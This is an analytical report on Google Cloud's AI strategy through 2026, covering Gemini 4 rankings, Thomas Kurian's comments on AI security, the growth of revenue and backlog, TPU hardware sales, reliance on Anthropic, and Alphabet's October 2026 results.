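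Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place outright on version 5 of the index, with a score of 59. It came first on four of the index's nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On a separate index for coding agents it came second, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That was a big improvement. In July, Pichai had conceded that Google needed to get better at coding, while denying that it was losing the race (Stanciuc, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, 2026). Several models, including the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Carbon on a test of office-style knowledge work.

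Only selected users had access to Argon and Carbon when Artificial Analysis published those results. On 19 November, Google replaced Argon in its Gemini app with Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third on the index, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

Kan and colleagues had dismissed the idea that new leaders might rescue DeepMind. The new leaders probably deserve only part of the credit, though, because Pichai had told investors in July that Google was already training Gemini 4. Google must have set aside chips for Gemini 4 before the August changes, while also supplying Anthropic.

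Google's sales to rivals up to 2026 therefore didn't stop it from building a leading model. But without those sales, DeepMind might have had enough chips to finish Gemini 3.5 Pro on time. Kan and colleagues say that Google quietly cancelled that model. Carbon's score also can't settle the argument about long contracts, because Google doesn't begin delivering the capacity in its largest Anthropic agreement until 2027. If those contracts leave DeepMind short of computing power, the effect will probably show in the models Google releases in 2027 and 2028.

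### What Kurian has said about AI's risks

Discussing cyber attacks in the April 2026 interview, Kurian said that finding a flaw in software depends on understanding code, so models will find flaws much faster as they get better at reading it. Companies will then have to repair them much faster too. He said Google had started work on this years earlier, and he gave it as the reason for buying Wiz, a cloud security company.

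Google's answer is to use AI for defence too. Kurian described three new Wiz agents that work in sequence. A "red" agent continually attacks the customer's own systems to find weaknesses, a "blue" agent works out what to fix, and a "green" agent fixes it. He also said another Google agent had cut some security investigations from 30 minutes to 30 seconds. These figures come from Kurian, who had an interest in selling the products, but the reasoning about faster attacks doesn't depend on them.

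He was also concerned about attackers hijacking the agents that companies use. A hijacked agent that can book appointments and change stock records can do real damage. Kurian's solution is to give each agent its own identity, separate from the identity of the employee it works for. The company can then limit what the agent may do, withdraw its permissions, and tell whether the employee or the agent carried out a transaction, which matters for legal liability. Lichtenberg reported that in December 2025 Kurian had named a failure to test for security and compromised models as one reason companies' AI projects fail.

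Thompson also asked whether AI models would do the work of most other business software. Kurian said he didn't expect other software companies to disappear, because many were building their own agents on Google's platform. He has an interest in saying so, since those companies are his customers and Gemini could compete with them.

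## How was the strategy explained to investors, and how much rests on a few labs?

Kurian speaks each September at an investor conference held by the bank Goldman Sachs. From 2024 to 2026 he argued that AI was good business for Google Cloud, but his evidence changed. He talked first about who was buying, then about how much customers had promised to spend, and then about how quickly Google was getting its money back.

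AI labs had a fairly small part in Kurian's 2024 talk, transcribed in Alphabet's *Thomas Kurian, CEO of Google Cloud at the Goldman Sachs Communacopia* (2024). He repeated his figures on AI start-ups and gave the example of Midjourney, which trained its models on TPUs and ran them on Nvidia GPUs, renting both from Google. Anthropic came up as a company whose models Google resold. Kurian gave no backlog figure and asked for some trust that AI would make money. He said Google had "been patient with AI" and that he expected returns because Google had put it into so many products.

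A year later, according to Alphabet's *Thomas Kurian, CEO of Google Cloud at the Goldman Sachs Communacopia* (2025), Kurian named four groups of customers for AI infrastructure and put the labs ahead of ordinary companies, financial firms and users of high-performance computing. He also said Cloud had a backlog of $106 billion and would turn more than half of it into revenue within two years.

That backlog covered only about half of Cloud's revenue. Half of $106 billion over two years is about $27 billion a year, and Cloud was already taking in more than $50 billion a year. The rest had to come from spending that nobody had contracted for, such as use beyond a customer's commitment.

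In September 2026 Kurian said Google's payback period on AI servers was "less than two years" overall, and half as long on its own chips as on GPUs, Haranas reported. He also said Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's. IEEE ComSoc quotes that claim without a unit, so it could refer to revenue, chips or computing power.

### What payback leaves out

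Payback is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. If a server costs $100,000 and earns $55,000 a year after electricity and upkeep, it pays for itself in about 22 months. A five-year contract would then leave more than three years of further income, which is why Kurian's claim matters so much to investors.

TPUs plausibly pay back faster, since Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. If Google spent equal amounts on both kinds of chip, an overall payback of two years would mean 18 months for TPUs and three years for GPUs. Kurian didn't give the actual mix.

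The bigger difficulty is that he was talking about the cost of servers, which also need buildings, power connections and networks. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said servers were about 60% of that quarter's spending on technical infrastructure, and data centres and networking equipment the other 40%. If the two-year figure covers servers alone, $60 of servers earns $30 a year, and recovering the full $100 of infrastructure spending takes three years and four months rather than two years. This calculation is a bit harsh on Google, because a building outlasts several generations of chips.

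It is also unclear what he counted as income. Many of Google's AI servers run Search and the Gemini app, where no outside customer pays rent, so someone has to decide how much of the advertising or subscription money each server earned. Any payback figure for a new server is also partly a forecast, which for machines rented on long contracts assumes the customer keeps paying.

### Revenue and backlog

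Cloud's growth rate rose in every quarter after mid-2025.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Backlog at quarter's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $13.6 billion | 32% | $106 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $15.2 billion | 34% | $155 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $17.7 billion | 48% | $240 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $462 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $514 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $567.7 billion (all of Alphabet) |

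The last backlog figure comes from Alphabet's quarterly filing, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The figure covers the whole company, so Cloud's own backlog was probably slightly smaller.

Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its profit roughly tripled. Operating income was $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*, and $6.6 billion two quarters later. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about $11.1 billion, based on a margin of 36.2%. In April, a Citi analyst had asked Ashkenazi about the theory that AI revenue is less profitable than other cloud revenue. She credited fast growth, which spreads costs more thinly, and efficient management by "Thomas and that team". Her answer has held up so far, though she also warned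 that depreciation on the new equipment would keep rising.

The backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Ashkenazi attributed the increase to businesses' demand for AI and the inclusion of TPU hardware sales, and said Google expected to recognise just over half of the total as revenue within 24 months. That would average at least $115 billion a year, compared with Cloud's run rate of $80 billion. Signed contracts had covered only about half of Cloud's current revenue in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 they covered more than all of it. Cloud's growth therefore depended much more on whether Google could deliver the capacity and whether a fairly small number of large customers could pay for it.

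### What growth means when Google sells the machines

Cloud's growth is harder to interpret now that its revenue includes sales of complete TPU systems, because revenue from a sale arrives all at once rather than gradually, as rental income does.

If a customer rents TPUs for $1 billion over five years, the deal adds $50 million to Google's revenue every quarter for 20 quarters. If another customer buys a system for $600 million, the sale adds the full amount in the quarter when Google delivers the system, and little or nothing after that. To match that revenue a year later, Google needs another sale of the same size. Ashkenazi told investors in April to expect revenue from such sales to vary from quarter to quarter with the timing of shipments.

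She also said Google would recognise only a small part of the revenue from its existing agreements in 2026 and the "vast majority" in 2027. She repeated this in July, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026). System sales contributed little to the 82% growth reported that month, and Tunguz (2026) quotes her as saying that growth had "accelerated meaningfully" even without them.

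System sales mattered more by October. Kurian doesn't usually take part in Alphabet's earnings calls, but he joined that month's call and spent much of his time on TPUs. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that system sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth. If they brought in more than about $3 billion, the rest of Cloud grew no faster than the previous quarter's 82%.

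Brian Nowak's forecast for Morgan Stanley suggests this is possible. He expected system sales to bring in $84 billion in 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 0.3 gigawatts he expected in the second half of 2026 would bring in about $8 billion. If half of that revenue had arrived in the third quarter, Cloud's growth without system sales would have been about 76%. Since Ashkenazi expected system sales to increase towards the end of the year, the third quarter's share was probably smaller and the underlying growth higher.

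The effect will be much larger in 2027. Nowak's $84 billion forecast for that year is more than two-thirds of Cloud's run rate in late 2026. He assumed a gross margin of 30%, meaning the profit left after the cost of making the systems but before research and sales staff. Cloud's margin is already higher than that after all operating costs, so on his numbers the hardware would raise growth and lower the margin. He forecast $108 billion for 2028, an increase of only 29%.

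Much of this revenue may come from Anthropic, if SemiAnalysis is right about its share of TPU shipments.

### How much depends on Anthropic

Cloud's dependence on Anthropic is usually estimated from the reported $200 billion commitment. That is 43% of the $462 billion backlog at the end of March. Spread evenly over five years, it is $40 billion a year, about a third of Cloud's $123 billion run rate in the third quarter of 2026.

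Both results are uncertain, partly because the $200 billion is unconfirmed. Anthropic and Google announced their largest agreement after the quarter ended, so the March backlog may not have included all of it. If it included none, the $200 billion must also be added to the total backlog, and the share falls to 30%. The new capacity also doesn't start until 2027, when Cloud's revenue will presumably be higher, so the estimate of a third of revenue is probably too high.

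A large part may have been in the March figure, since Anthropic signed its hosting contract with Google that month and the backlog rose by $222 billion in the quarter. Few other customers seem able to account for a rise that large.

Anthropic's own filing gives a firmer basis for an estimate. The minimum it lists, $121.3 billion, is about 21% of Alphabet's latest backlog, and the yearly average of $16.5 billion is about 13% of Cloud's run rate. A fifth of the backlog therefore seems the best estimate of what Anthropic is firmly bound to pay. Its real share could be higher, because the minimum leaves out its later TPU purchases, and two-fifths is possible if the press report was right.

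As far as outsiders can tell, Google Cloud's reliance on AI labs is mostly reliance on Anthropic. Meta's reported deal would be roughly 2% of the backlog, and OpenAI's spending is unknown.

Alphabet's executives have described the customer base as broad. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Pichai said the backlog represented a "wide breadth" of customers. In July 2026 he told investors that demand was "diversified" across products, customers, countries and industries, according to Alphabet (2026). Both statements can be true even if one customer accounts for a fifth or more of the contracts. Ashkenazi said in April that most of the backlog came from "typical" cloud contracts, but she was separating rentals from hardware sales, so a very large rental to Anthropic could still count as typical.

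On the April call, Pichai's examples of TPU customers were the AI lab Thinking Machines Lab, a trading firm and a robotics company. He didn't include Anthropic, which had announced its multi-gigawatt agreement three weeks earlier. In October Kurian said Cloud had 18 product lines with more than $1 billion each in yearly revenue. That shows a wide range of products, but they are only certain to account for $18 billion out of about $123 billion, and one customer can buy several of them.

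Accounting rules may not require Alphabet to say more. A listed American company has to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its company-wide revenue. Alphabet's revenue is running at about $510 billion a year, so even payments of $40 billion a year from Anthropic would be under 8% of the total.

If Anthropic stopped paying, other customers would probably take some of the capacity, because computing power is scarce. Pichai said in April that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. This is the best argument against worrying about concentration. It is weaker in the most serious case, where Anthropic can't pay, because the cause might also reduce other customers' demand for AI chips.

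Large AI developers are also trying to use a wider range of chips. OpenAI is designing its own with Broadcom and expected to deploy the first in the second half of 2026. Meta has announced four of its own. IEEE ComSoc reported that Anthropic was in talks to rent Microsoft's in-house chips. If Anthropic added another supplier, Google would mainly risk losing Anthropic's spending above its minimum commitment and the renewal of its contract.

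### When the supplier is also the investor

Google has invested in Anthropic, which is also a Cloud customer, but most of what Anthropic owes has to come from sources other than Google. If Anthropic could pay only because of Google's investment, Cloud's revenue would be a poor guide to real demand.

The more serious problem is that Alphabet both expects revenue from Anthropic and owns part of the company. Its profits also move with the value of such holdings. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported $37.7 billion of income from outside its operations, mostly unrealised gains on shares in private companies, compared with operating income of $39.7 billion. Some of those gains probably came from its stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic got into trouble, Cloud's revenue and Alphabet's investments would suffer together.

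Rijo found that Alphabet had promised $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It may have to pay if the tenants don't. If a tenant that doesn't pay is also a large Cloud customer, Google could lose that customer's revenue and have to cover its bills at the same time. The backlog also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, so Anthropic isn't the only customer that Google partly owns.

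Management has mostly replied by citing demand and returns. In April, Pichai said Google was investing on "tangible demand signals" and judging its plans by return on invested capital, which is profit compared with the money put in. Like Kurian, he mentioned economies of scale. Ashkenazi pointed to growth in Search and Cloud as evidence that the spending was working. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the demand isn't real, but they don't address what Alphabet would lose if its largest AI customer failed.

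### The October 2026 results

Alphabet raised about $85 billion by selling shares in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. In the presentation for the sale (Alphabet, 2026), Pichai told investors that AI was "turbocharging Cloud". The sale was slightly awkward because Alphabet's cloud chief had criticised the labs for depending on outside investors, although Alphabet, unlike those labs, was making large profits.

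In the results published on 28 October, Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion, more than double the year before and equal to 121% of the cash its operations produced, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, compared with plus $10.1 billion in the first quarter and minus $5.9 billion in the second. Long-term debt reached $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier.

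Google's cash flow can be negative even if Kurian's claim about payback is true. If Google spends $100 on servers this year and $200 next year, and each server earns back half its cost every year, the first batch brings in $50 while Google is paying out $200. Every server may be a good investment, but the company spends more cash than it takes in until its spending stops growing so fast. Until then, investors have to decide whether to trust the payback figure.

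Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Few analysts blamed Cloud. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, who wrote that Cloud had done its job and that "the problem is everything else". Search revenue had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected. Alphabet also recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments. The analyst Luke Lango traced the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and dismissed it as "accounting noise".

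Cloud can't be fully separated from the rest of Alphabet, because about half of the company's capital spending is for Cloud. Lango himself thought the market was punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money to pay for its AI build-out. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, was more worried about operating profit, which was $40.6 billion when analysts expected $43.2 billion. He argued that AI spending had previously hurt only cash flow and was now starting to reduce profits too, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026).

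Ashkenazi kept the forecast for 2026 capital spending at $195 billion to $205 billion and said it would exceed $300 billion in 2027.
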